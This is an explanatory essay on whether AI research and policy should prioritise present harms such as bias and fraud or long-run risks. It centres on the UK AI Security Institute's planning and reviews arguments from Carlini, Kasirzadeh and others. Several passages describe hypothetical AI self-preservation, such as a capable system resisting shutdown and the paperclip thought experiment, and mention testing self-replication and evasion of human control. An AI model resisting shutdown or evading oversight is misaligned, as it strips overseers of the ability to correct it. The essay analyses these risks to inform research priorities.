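# Reducing urgent AI harms or exploring what AI systems can do: how communities divide their attention

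## What is competing for attention

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, hold conversations, produce images and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The people who study, regulate and build them disagree about where to direct limited effort. Some prioritize the harms these systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, abusive images and bad advice to people in crisis. Others prioritize finding out what the systems can do and whether, over years, they may lead to a loss of human control, power in very few hands or large benefits. The dispute was already present in academic papers in the 2010s, before today's systems existed. It reached a wide public with the open letters of 2023 and intensified again with the warnings of September 2026.

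The AI Security Institute has to decide how to divide its work between reducing urgent harms and exploring what AI systems can do every time it plans a year, and it must now do so for 2027. The British government set up the institute, a research organisation within government, in November 2023 to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. In mid-2026 it reported £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of national computing facilities. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

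The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six areas of risk: cyberattacks, science that could be used for medicine or weapons, ordinary crime, systems that act without meaningful human oversight, the effects of widespread AI use on the economy and society, and the manipulation of people. When choosing among risks, staff consider whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI systems make it worse, and whether a government body is best placed to provide the remedy. These criteria do not include whether the harm is already happening, and the list covers both fraud and AI systems that might escape human control.

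In February 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee to explain why he had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which he left to other programmes in his department. The letter also announced a new team on criminal misuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

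A hiring system that marks down women and a scam that uses a cloned voice both cause harm now, but the institute kept only the scam in its remit, so the line Kyle drew did not separate present harms from future ones. Whether the victims of bias lost anything depends on how much the other programmes can do, and Kyle gave no budgets or staff numbers for those programmes.

The pressures on next year's plan are just as mixed. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want the institute to help build a British industry of firms that test AI systems. They also want it to take on neglected research, such as how to trace what AI agents (systems that take actions on a computer rather than only answering) do. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted to a parliamentary committee a letter in which the institute warned that AI's abilities could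 advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them. At the same hearing, he said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline a week earlier (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). A good computer-security researcher could spend 2027 working on either the oversight of more capable AI or AI-assisted cyberattacks.

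### Three aims that people treat as two

Reducing immediate harms, exploring what systems can do and preparing for long-run consequences are different jobs, though people often fold exploration and preparation together.

Work to reduce immediate harms starts from damage that is already evident. The AI Security Institute reports that criminals already use AI for cybercrime and impersonation scams. To find out how readily AI models help them, its staff wrote requests for assistance with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a large set, and sent them to a variety of models. A language model then graded each reply as substantial, insubstantial or a refusal. A high number of substantial replies suggests a gap that the developer can close. The institute acknowledges that the method covered only text and single requests, and that it measured whether a model complied but not whether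 the answer would have helped a criminal.

Preparing for long-run consequences means building defences for conditions that do not yet exist. The AI Security Institute, for example, tests whether systems have the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Success rates on these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although its researchers had found no evidence of a model attempting this spontaneously. Preparation can also take forms other than testing, such as a treaty or research into how AI will reshape jobs, for which HM Treasury has set aside £10 million a year.

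In open-ended exploration, people have no fixed target and try out a system to learn which abilities and failures it has. By May 2025 the institute had built more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability, but it found that such quick tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do. It therefore also has security and AI specialists work together to probe a model freely. Among other things, they try to establish the least human help an agent needs to complete a task. This measurement serves both of the other aims. An agent that needs only a little help makes a criminal of modest skill more dangerous this year, and success without any help is evidence about whether people could keep control of the agent's successors.

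Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say in *What Is AI Safety?* that preventing harm from AI systems requires understanding how they behave. They would count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased loan decision or a catastrophe. Under this definition, what counts as safety research depends on the researcher's purpose. If two people ran the same experiment and learned the same thing, one to protect the public and the other out of curiosity, only the first would be doing safety research.

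Curiosity and profit drive a good deal of the exploration of what AI systems can do. A biologist wants to know whether a model can plan an experiment, and a company wants to know what it can sell. Testing has also become a business. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections that the world market for checking AI systems will reach as much as $276 billion a year by 2030, though the top end of a market forecast warrants some suspicion. People would pay for exploration even if nobody worried about harm, so the amount of exploration is a poor measure of how much anyone cares about the long run.

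### The communities and what they count as evidence

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who work mainly on fairness, accountability and the present social effects of AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces the community to older traditions of studying how algorithms affect society, and dates its rise to when systems in real use began to produce visible, documented harms. Its two main conferences both started in 2018. The community tends to value evidence from interviews and fieldwork with the people a system affects, and from audits of systems in use that measure, for example, how differently a tool treats two groups.

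The AI safety community works mainly on keeping increasingly capable AI under control and preventing catastrophe. Its central worry goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to improve itself would leave human intelligence far behind. Baum (2018) quotes the prediction in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. AI safety became an organised field in the mid-2010s. It formed around "alignment", the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and drew on Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good. The community accepts mathematical argument, experiments on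 models and tests of dangerous abilities as evidence, and its members will reason about systems that nobody has built. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled the field's literature for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, the field had no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, so they also had to collect preprints from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

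*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety researchers as framing alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers as framing it as a problem of justice, which is probably too simple. Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers from across the two fields how useful they found studies of people, compared with methods such as automated tests, for investigating four risks. Researchers who study technology in its social setting favoured studies of people, and technical researchers did too, but less strongly. Of the 93, 77 identified with more than one research area. However, Bo and colleagues did most of their recruiting through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the respondents may well be friendlier to the other field than the two communities at large. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t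 binary — they’re plural*, argue that the two camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many views.

Both communities are much smaller than the group that builds and extends AI systems. That group's founders in the 1950s and 1960s hoped to make machines that think as people do. When early predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical problems and grew wary of talk about the far future, which they thought would make them less respectable. According to Baum, many AI researchers judge work by its intellectual merit, which wins grants and publication in leading journals, and consider its effects on society someone else's job. They usually demonstrate merit with a better score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about an advisor who "just wants to improve on the benchmarks and achieve AGI", or artificial general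 intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Baum thought the most important division was between people who develop AI for its own sake and people who develop it for society's benefit. He wrote before chatbots became a mass product, and many builders now care about sales at least as much as intellectual merit.

### What "attention" consists of

Attention here means researchers' time, money, computing power, press coverage and lawmakers' time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the whole dispute as a struggle over these scarce resources. The distraction hypothesis claims that attention to existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms. It is most plausible where the supply of a resource is fixed, and some of these supplies are more fixed than others.

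Lawmakers' time comes closest to being a fixed resource, because a committee can't reuse an hour. But two subjects can share an hour, as loss of control and the attack on the pensions ministry did on 30 November. Politicians can also give more hours to AI by taking them from unrelated subjects. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. Space on a newspaper's front page works in much the same way.

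Funding can more easily cover several areas at once. The package that gave the institute its additional £120 million also included £165 million for defence against biological threats, in addition to the money for research on jobs. The Treasury had to find these sums somewhere, but it did not have to take them from work on bias.

Researchers' time is harder to expand. When Bo and colleagues asked what held back studies of people, respondents rated lack of time highest, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.3 for lack of funding and 1.8 for lack of participants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. The institute pays less than private companies, and a bigger budget does not by itself produce more people with the right training.

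The cost of research also matters. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said purely computational work cost less than $1,000 a paper. Another had abandoned a neuroscience study of people using AI, which would have cost about $300,000, after losing a grant. If these figures are at all typical, dividing money equally between the two kinds of research would produce far more results from computational work than from studies of people.

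A government can buy more computing power, just as it can spend more money. But a chip running one experiment cannot run another, just as a lawmaker cannot spend the same hour on two issues. What the research produces, however, can be shared by many users at once. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and several other national institutes use it. Researchers who study fraud and researchers who study loss of control can use a tool like that at the same time.

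### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

Many writers call the two priorities "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that these labels mix up four separate matters: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. One definition they examine identifies near-term issues by when they arise, but long-term issues by how advanced the technology is.

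The four do not always go together. A lending system in use today might widen inequality for generations, so a current technology could have distant effects. A harm's severity also does not depend on how far off it is. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, respondents rated biased decisions as both relatively imminent and high in risk, the erosion of human skills as imminent but lower in risk, and human extinction as high in risk but further off. Confusing the four also leads people to argue past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's case for worrying about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument never assumed that it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

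As Bristow and colleagues point out, the label "near-term" can also make people who care about discrimination sound short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters those who apply it to themselves. The labels may be inaccurate too, since bias will be around for the foreseeable future and failures of control could do serious damage within a decade.

"Immediate harm" and "long-run consequences" are somewhat safer terms. Immediate harm is damage that AI systems in use today do to people. Long-run consequences are the effects people expect from more capable AI, or from AI's spread over years. A single system can produce both, and a problem can move from one category to the other. For example, in May 2025 the institute described AI-driven cyberattacks largely as a risk that more proficient systems might bring. In November 2026 Burnham told Parliament that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks that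 month than in the previous six months combined.

### What evidence can settle

Some of the disagreement is about values, which data can't settle, but a good part is about facts. Incident databases, which are public collections of reported cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, can establish that a kind of harm occurs, but not how common it is. Open-ended tests can reveal an ability or a failure before it hurts anyone. Surveys of experts and the public show who favours which priority. Experiments can test the distraction hypothesis on individual readers by showing them a warning about extinction and then measuring whether they care less about discrimination. Counts of papers, researchers and money show where effort has gone, but explaining why it went there requires case histories of particular decisions, such as the one that took bias off the institute's list.

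## Arguments for putting one aim first, and for refusing the choice

### Why immediate harms might come first

People who would put immediate harms first often argue that scarce effort should go to problems that people know exist and can work on. They count discrimination and fraud among these, but not superhuman machines. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about "overpopulation on Mars". Nobody has set foot there, so he didn't see how anyone could work on the problem productively. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and argue that the foremost concern should be the suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technologies can cause.

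In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors already work this way. They treat many people who turn out to be well as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack does far more harm than a false alarm. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks uncertain dangers deserve no effort. It is a weaker answer to Ng, who also doubted that anyone knew what to do, because showing that a danger is serious doesn't show that anyone can currently reduce it.

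Other people argue that we owe more to people who are alive, and above all to the worst off, than to people who may never be born. Since AI already hurts living people, they put those people's claims first. The BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) calls for an altruism that first ensures minimally good lives for people living now and addresses global gaps in wealth and power. But a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, including the poorest. Price counts eight billion potential victims without including future people. A special duty to the living therefore favours working on immediate harms only if catastrophe is far off or very unlikely, which is a question of fact.

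The distraction argument is the most familiar of all. Baum quotes an early version from 2016, in which Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called warnings about superhuman AI "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, has since made the same charge, as have the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and an editorial in the journal *Nature*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows:

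1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim their proposals at future systems.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
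3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they are. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings multiplied, but they think the arrival of ChatGPT explains both more simply. They add that extra investment could also pay for work on present harms, and that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the best-known warning about extinction alongside technology executives. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, so he has a stake in the answer, but the point about ChatGPT still seems right.

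The distraction argument also has a gap that better evidence would not close. If two problems compete for attention, each distracts from the other, so calling only one of them the distraction assumes that the other matters more. Someone who thought extinction likely could use the same argument against work on bias. The argument can establish that attention to one problem detracts from the other, which can be tested, as Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have shown with experiments on readers. Writing for the Future of Life Institute (2018), Viktoriya Krakovna saw little competition for money or talent, partly because the two kinds of problem attract different people. She did see some competition for media coverage, and noted that current concerns could in theory have nearly all the airtime.

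Some critics add that talk of catastrophe suits AI companies. Müller and Spielkamp give the most careful version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, the September 2025 position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. They reason that a company's profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore fund research on superintelligence and look responsible without hurting its business, whereas accountability for present harms would cost it money now. They conclude that companies gain from a focus on distant catastrophe and that this focus deserves suspicion.

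Companies' warnings about catastrophic AI probably do deserve some suspicion, but companies' interests differ. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also criticised the focus on existential risk. A firm that wants to sell AI with few restrictions can benefit as much from dismissing catastrophe as from dwelling on it. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, accept that executives who talk only about the long run while fighting regulation are playing down today's dangers. That doesn't make the long-run dangers small. An executive's motive is a reason to look for evidence from people without shares in the company, and some of the most prominent warnings came from academics.

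### Why long-run consequences might come first

The argument from scale starts with a principle of equality. Baum attributes it to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, and it runs like this:

1. All human lives have equal value, including lives that have not yet begun.
2. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today.
3. Advanced AI might end that future or permanently damage it, and work done now can make this less likely.
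4. Therefore, even a small reduction in the risk does more good than most work on present problems.

Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. In expectation, it saves 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today. If a trillion more people could live in the future provided humanity survives, it also saves a million of them in expectation, and few projects that help only people alive today could save as many. Baum calls it ironic that the principle behind opposition to racial bias also leads people to set racial bias aside.

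Müller and Spielkamp object that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI come from experts' opinions about something unprecedented, and can't be tested the way a coin's probability of landing heads can be, by tossing it many times. They also reject treating a person's moral worth as a quantity that a larger quantity can outweigh. In many theories of rights, some acts wrong a person no matter how much good they do elsewhere. A further objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster.

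Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry but thinks it irrelevant here, because the probabilities that AI experts give are "very far from tiny". He also denies that decisions have to wait for objective probabilities. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, nobody had run large trials of how its seals behaved in freezing weather. The engineers still warned against launching, and they were right. But such judgements can differ widely. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

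The case for preventing human extinction depends less on the trillions of future people than either side suggests. A 1% chance of a disaster that killed everyone alive would mean an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would put preventing it among most people's top priorities. Anyone who accepts a figure like 1%, and thinks that work now could reduce it, has a strong case without longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If someone puts the chance at one in a billion, their case does depend on future people, and the objections about false precision are then serious.

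A separate argument for putting the prevention of extinction first is that nobody can recover from it, whereas people can correct a biased program and compensate those it rejected. Those who fear losing control of AI add that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and gathers resources. A very capable system with a badly chosen goal might therefore resist attempts to switch it off, and might be clever enough to succeed, leaving people no chance to correct the mistake. Richards and his co-authors reply that such a system would have to get past many natural checkpoints at which people could intervene. Immediate harms can also be permanent, as when someone dies after following a chatbot's advice, but other people can learn from that death, while extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

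The argument from neglect is that an extra researcher usually achieves more where few others work, and few people study the long-run dangers of AI, so an extra researcher should study those. This was easier to argue in the 2010s, when most AI researchers avoided the subject. Müller and Spielkamp now complain that long-run concerns receive "outsized resources". Neglect can also favour problems between present harms and long-run dangers. Prunkl and Whittlestone chose to study the medium-to-long-term effects of current and somewhat more advanced systems because others had neglected them. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, because work on present harms tends to follow scandals and work on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide decisions.

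The last argument is that work on some defences has to start before a dangerous system exists, because they take years to build and the system could arrive before they are ready. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two writers associated with effective altruism, think that "some solutions need to be started well in advance". But people who prepare early may prepare for the wrong kind of system. Much of the older writing on catastrophe was about agents that learn by trial and error in pursuit of a goal. The systems that reached the public first had learned mainly by predicting text, although developers now train them to act as agents as well. The Cambridge essay calls this problem the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear, they are often too hard to change. Long lead times are a good reason to start early on defences that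 would be useful against several kinds of system, but they do little to justify betting heavily on one detailed scenario.

### Reconciling the camps

Baum calls those who want attention on existing and near-term AI "presentists", and those who want it on the potential for radically transformative AI "futurists". He thinks both groups would do better to stop arguing with each other. He would rather divide the debate between "societalists", who develop AI for society's benefit, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. As an example, he rewrites Crawford's complaint about distraction to say that celebrating AI as an intellectual triumph distracts from problems that include both discrimination and existential risk.

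Baum suggests three things that presentists and futurists could do together. They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work, and that norm might last, as norms against slavery have, until systems that are now distant become products. They could do technical research on preventing unintended harm from any AI system. They could also build up expertise in government, so that officials who learn about AI by regulating today's products are ready for later ones. Baum would usually lead with near-term problems, because researchers and politicians are more willing to listen to concerns about them. That is a sensible tactic, but it doesn't settle how much effort should go to work that only one camp wants.

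Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, look for connections between the problems themselves and see reasons for each side to use the other's work. They rest much of this on path dependence, the tendency of early choices about a technology to restrict later ones. Research directions, policies and collaborations established now could significantly affect what happens later, so those who worry about the long run should care about present decisions. Those who work on present harms could benefit from the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

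Some legal measures can serve both aims. Tokson and colleagues point to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The same exercise can show whether the model produces abusive text, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Rules that make companies liable for harm also encourage them to test whatever they build next carefully. *Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a measure without agreeing about why it is right. For example, a civil rights lawyer and someone who fears a machine takeover could both support compulsory testing.

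Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Now, Later, and Lasting*, also call both short-term and long-term effects "of critical importance". The first of their ten recommendations is to invest in understanding what AI systems can and cannot do, which helps with both. Agreeing with all this doesn't settle how to divide a budget. A test that covers both problems saves effort, but somebody still has to decide whether the next one will look for bias in hiring or for an ability to evade human control.

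### Four dimensions and two examples

Prunkl and Whittlestone describe such a choice more exactly by separating four dimensions that they say "near-term" and "long-term" confuse, each a matter of degree: *capabilities*, *impacts* (how far off the effects are), *certainty* and *extremity*. Capabilities and impacts describe what someone studies, while certainty and extremity help to explain why they chose it. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the division comes from a tension between wanting to work on extreme problems and on problems that people understand well.

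Biased hiring software is one of the clearest cases of immediate harm. Amazon's hiring algorithm learned from the company's records of mostly male hires, and it rated women lower. AI-assisted cyberattacks are harder to classify.

| Dimension | Biased hiring software | AI-assisted cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing systems, including quite simple ones | Existing models, with more capable ones likely to make attacks worse |
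| Impacts | Lost jobs now; entrenched inequality if the practice spreads | Theft, blackmail and disruption now; perhaps failures of essential services later |
| Certainty | High for the mechanism; lower for the total damage | High that attacks happen; low for how severe they could become |
| Extremity | Serious for each applicant and potentially widespread, but not a threat to survival | From one victim's files to a national power grid |

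The hiring software's harms are mostly near and fairly certain, though it may also have long-run effects. Harms from cyberattacks range from near and certain to distant and uncertain, and new evidence can quickly change where they fall. CyberGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, measures how well language models find known flaws in about a thousand programs. The best model succeeded on about 13% when the test came out in 2025. By that autumn, a newer model reached 66% when given thirty tries at each, and an attacker can usually try again. A researcher who works on such attacks doesn't have to choose between the camps, but still has to choose between protecting this year's victims and studying what next year's models could do.

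### When small harms add up to a catastrophe

All the arguments so far treat existential risk as separate from everyday harm. Kasirzadeh (2024) questions this separation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She calls the usual picture decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the standard thought experiment, people ask a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires more computers to do this better, uses its new abilities to acquire still more, and removes the humans who might turn it off.

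Accumulative risk instead builds up as many AI systems cause smaller disruptions, which spread between the economy, politics and the military and make one another worse. Society gradually loses its ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines the world of 2040 after years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, having already been weakened by manipulation. Years of fabricated media have left people unwilling to trust one another, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

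If this is how a catastrophe might come about, some work on immediate harms is also work on existential risk. In Kasirzadeh's story, the cyberattack triggers the catastrophe, and discriminatory profiling is one of the strains that came before it. She would also use different institutions to prevent accumulating damage than the central international controls, like those on nuclear weapons, that she would use against a single superintelligence. She wants a network of watchdogs, each covering a particular sector, that share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system.

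Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic damage showed. But the world recovered from most of that damage, so the example is better evidence that harm can spread than that collapse would be permanent. She acknowledges that the process has yet to be simulated, and she gives no probability for her 2040 scenario. She has shown that the two kinds of risk could be connected, but it is unknown how much reducing bias in hiring would lower the chance of extinction, and the effect may be very small.

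### Carlini's keynote and the reply from Brown

In a talk at the Conference on Language Modeling in Montreal in October 2025, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher at the AI company Anthropic, defended working on everything at once. In an extended written version, *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) warned readers that he would gain financially if language models succeeded. He discussed many harms, from higher electricity bills near data centres to job losses, mass surveillance and human extinction. Among the harms that had already happened, he described a lawsuit in which the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself.

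Carlini's main comparison is with protests at a coal-fired power plant. Some of the protesters live nearby and breathe the soot. Others, who usually live further away, fear what burning coal will do to the climate over decades. A third group opposes both because it wants the power and doesn't care about the consequences. He thinks the neighbours and the climate campaigners are natural allies, and that people who worry about different harms from AI should likewise unite against those who push ahead without care for safety.

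The comparison holds as long as the remedy is to burn less coal, which helps both the neighbours and the climate campaigners. A filter that catches the soot helps only the neighbours. AI harms have both kinds of remedy. Slower or more careful development might reduce many harms together, but correcting a hiring program's bias does little to keep a more advanced system under control.

Carlini rejected the idea that one set of harms distracts from the other, for three reasons. First, he said he was trying to win over researchers who were making models more capable, rather than move researchers between present and future harms. He counted about 80% of the conference's papers as being about improving language models, while 20% had something to do with safety on a very generous count and 10% on a stricter one. Second, he argued that a good researcher on one problem may be a poor one on another.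 Third, he thought that even if the number of researchers were fixed, progress against any of these harms, for now, helps on balance with the rest.

That last claim matters most and has the least support, because Carlini gave no worked example. Kasirzadeh gives a partial one. Methods for making models interpretable, developed with social risks in mind, led to research into models' internal workings that people now pursue because they fear existential risk. Carlini himself described how the two sides might stop agreeing. Some people who fear extinction would like every computer chip to report its calculations to a government, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. That would be reasonable if the danger were real, but otherwise people would lose an enormous amount of privacy for nothing. But he thought society was still so far from taking sensible precautions that the two sides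 could agree on the next steps.

He also told the audience that their view of which risks are important depends largely on how good they expect the models to become. If he knew that progress would stop within a year or so, he would advise against working on the more speculative dangers. If he knew that models would be able to do any human task within two years, he would favour working on the long-run ones. He didn't know which would happen, so he recommended that people write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. He now spends about half his time on risks that he would once have called science fiction. Models have kept improving in the year since he spoke, which by his reasoning strengthens the case for working on those risks.

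Researchers at Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign replied in *Imagining Dystopias*. They liked the sentiment but said Carlini had falsely assumed that the two kinds of research were equally funded and supported. They called this a matter of equality versus equity, meaning that equal treatment is unfair when people start from unequal positions. In their account, billionaires who benefit from language models pay for research on existential risk, while the Trump administration's cuts fall disproportionately on the universities and civil society groups that study AI's effects on people. They added that "People who have to imagine dystopias are not living in them," so being scared of a problem is not a good enough guide to what to work on.

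The Brown University researchers have found a weakness in the keynote. Its advice to work on whatever suits your skills lets funders decide the overall balance between subjects. If funders prefer one subject, more people will acquire the skills for it, and the result will look like free choice. But unequal funding does not show that one side's money came at the other's expense. The administration made the cuts the researchers describe, and nothing in their reply suggests that safety researchers asked for those cuts. Carlini and his critics could campaign together to restore the money without contradicting their own views.

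AlgorithmWatch is less hopeful about an alliance. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and accept that research on them and work on accountability could in theory inform each other. But they think cooperation breaks down once one side puts existential risk in a category of its own, because no present harm can then outweigh it. In their words, "one framework is designed to override the other". They also object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, since people then ask how to align it instead of whether to build it. And they suspect that longtermists underrate dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against an existential threat. Their alternative puts rights and democratic control first, and includes assessing how a system affects people's rights and investigating cases of discrimination.

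Their criticism applies to anyone who multiplies small probabilities by trillions of future lives, but it applies poorly to Carlini and Price, whose arguments don't depend on that calculation. A theory of rights also doesn't automatically favour present harms. If people have a right not to be killed, they plausibly have a claim against a company that exposes them to a serious risk of death without their consent, even if the death would come in 2040.

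### Disagreements about facts and about values

Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish empirical disagreements from normative ones, and many of the disputes above contain some of each. The empirical questions include how quickly AI will improve, whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that don't yet exist, whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from discrimination, who receives the funding, and whether one safety measure helps with several harms. The probability of a catastrophe is also an empirical question. Nobody can settle it yet, but people who disagree about it can at least say what evidence would change their minds.

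Some of the questions in this debate are about values: whether we owe more to the living than to future people, whether the worst off should come first, and whether a large enough benefit can ever justify violating someone's rights. How to act on a probability that nobody can check is also partly a question of values, because the answer depends on which mistake a person would rather risk.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine giving everyone the same forecast. Carlini says he would steer people away from the more speculative risks if it showed that AI progress was about to stop. Someone who believes that the worst off come first would probably keep working on fairness whatever the forecast, unless it showed that the worst off faced a greater threat.

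## Models of dividing effort between known problems and unknown ones

Even people with the same forecast and the same values would have to decide how many researchers to put on each kind of work. Statisticians, organisation theorists and philosophers of science have studied that decision for decades, mostly without AI in mind. The arithmetic behind their answers is easiest to see with a very small team.

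### An illustration with five researchers

The numbers in this example are invented. Each of five researchers can either work on known harms or explore. The first to work on known harms takes the most productive task and averts 10 units of harm. The second, third, fourth and fifth avert 8, 6, 4 and 2 units.

Explorers look for a harm of 15 units that nobody has noticed yet. Each explorer has a 30% chance of finding it if the others miss it. The chance that k explorers all miss it is therefore 0.7^k, so they avert an expected 15(1 − 0.7^k) units. One explorer averts 4.5 units and two avert 7.65. If the hidden harm is twice as large, the formula becomes 30(1 − 0.7^k).

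| On known harms | Exploring | Known harm averted | Hidden harm averted (15 units) | Total | Hidden harm averted (30 units) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 1 | 28 | 4.5 | **32.5** | 9 | 37 |
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 7.65 | 31.65 | 15.3 | **39.3** |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 9.86 | 27.86 | 19.71 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 11.40 | 21.40 | 22.80 | 32.80 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 12.48 | 12.48 | 24.96 | 24.96 |

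A manager can find the best split of five people by starting with everyone on known harms and moving one person at a time to look for hidden ones. If the hidden harm is 15 units, moving the first person gives up 2 units and gains 4.5. Moving a second would give up 4 and gain only 3.15, so the best split is four people on known harms and one searching. If the hidden harm is 30 units, the first move gives up 2 and gains 9, and the second gives up 4 and gains 6.3. A third would give up 6 and gain only 4.41, so the best split is three on known harms and two searching.

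Economists call what one more person would add the marginal return. Comparing marginal returns can give a very different answer from comparing how important two problems are. A hidden harm of 30 units is as large as all the known harms combined, yet under the best plan only two of the five people look for it.

Moving people one at a time works only if each extra person adds less than the one before. *The simple economics of research portfolios* makes a general case for running several uncertain projects at once, except where returns increase with scale. Suppose a lone explorer averted 1 unit of harm and a pair averted 12. Moving one person would lower the total from 30 to 29, and a cautious manager would stop there, although moving two would raise it to 36. The AI Security Institute's open-ended probing of models may well have increasing returns of this kind, because it needs security and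 AI specialists working together.

### What it is worth to find out

If the team doesn't know whether the hidden harm is 15 or 30 units, and both are equally likely, its best option is to plan for the average, 22.5. It then assigns three people to known harms and two to exploring, which averts an expected 35.48 units. With a perfect forecast, the team would assign four people to known harms and one to exploring when the hidden harm is small, and three and two when it is large, averting an average of 35.9 units.

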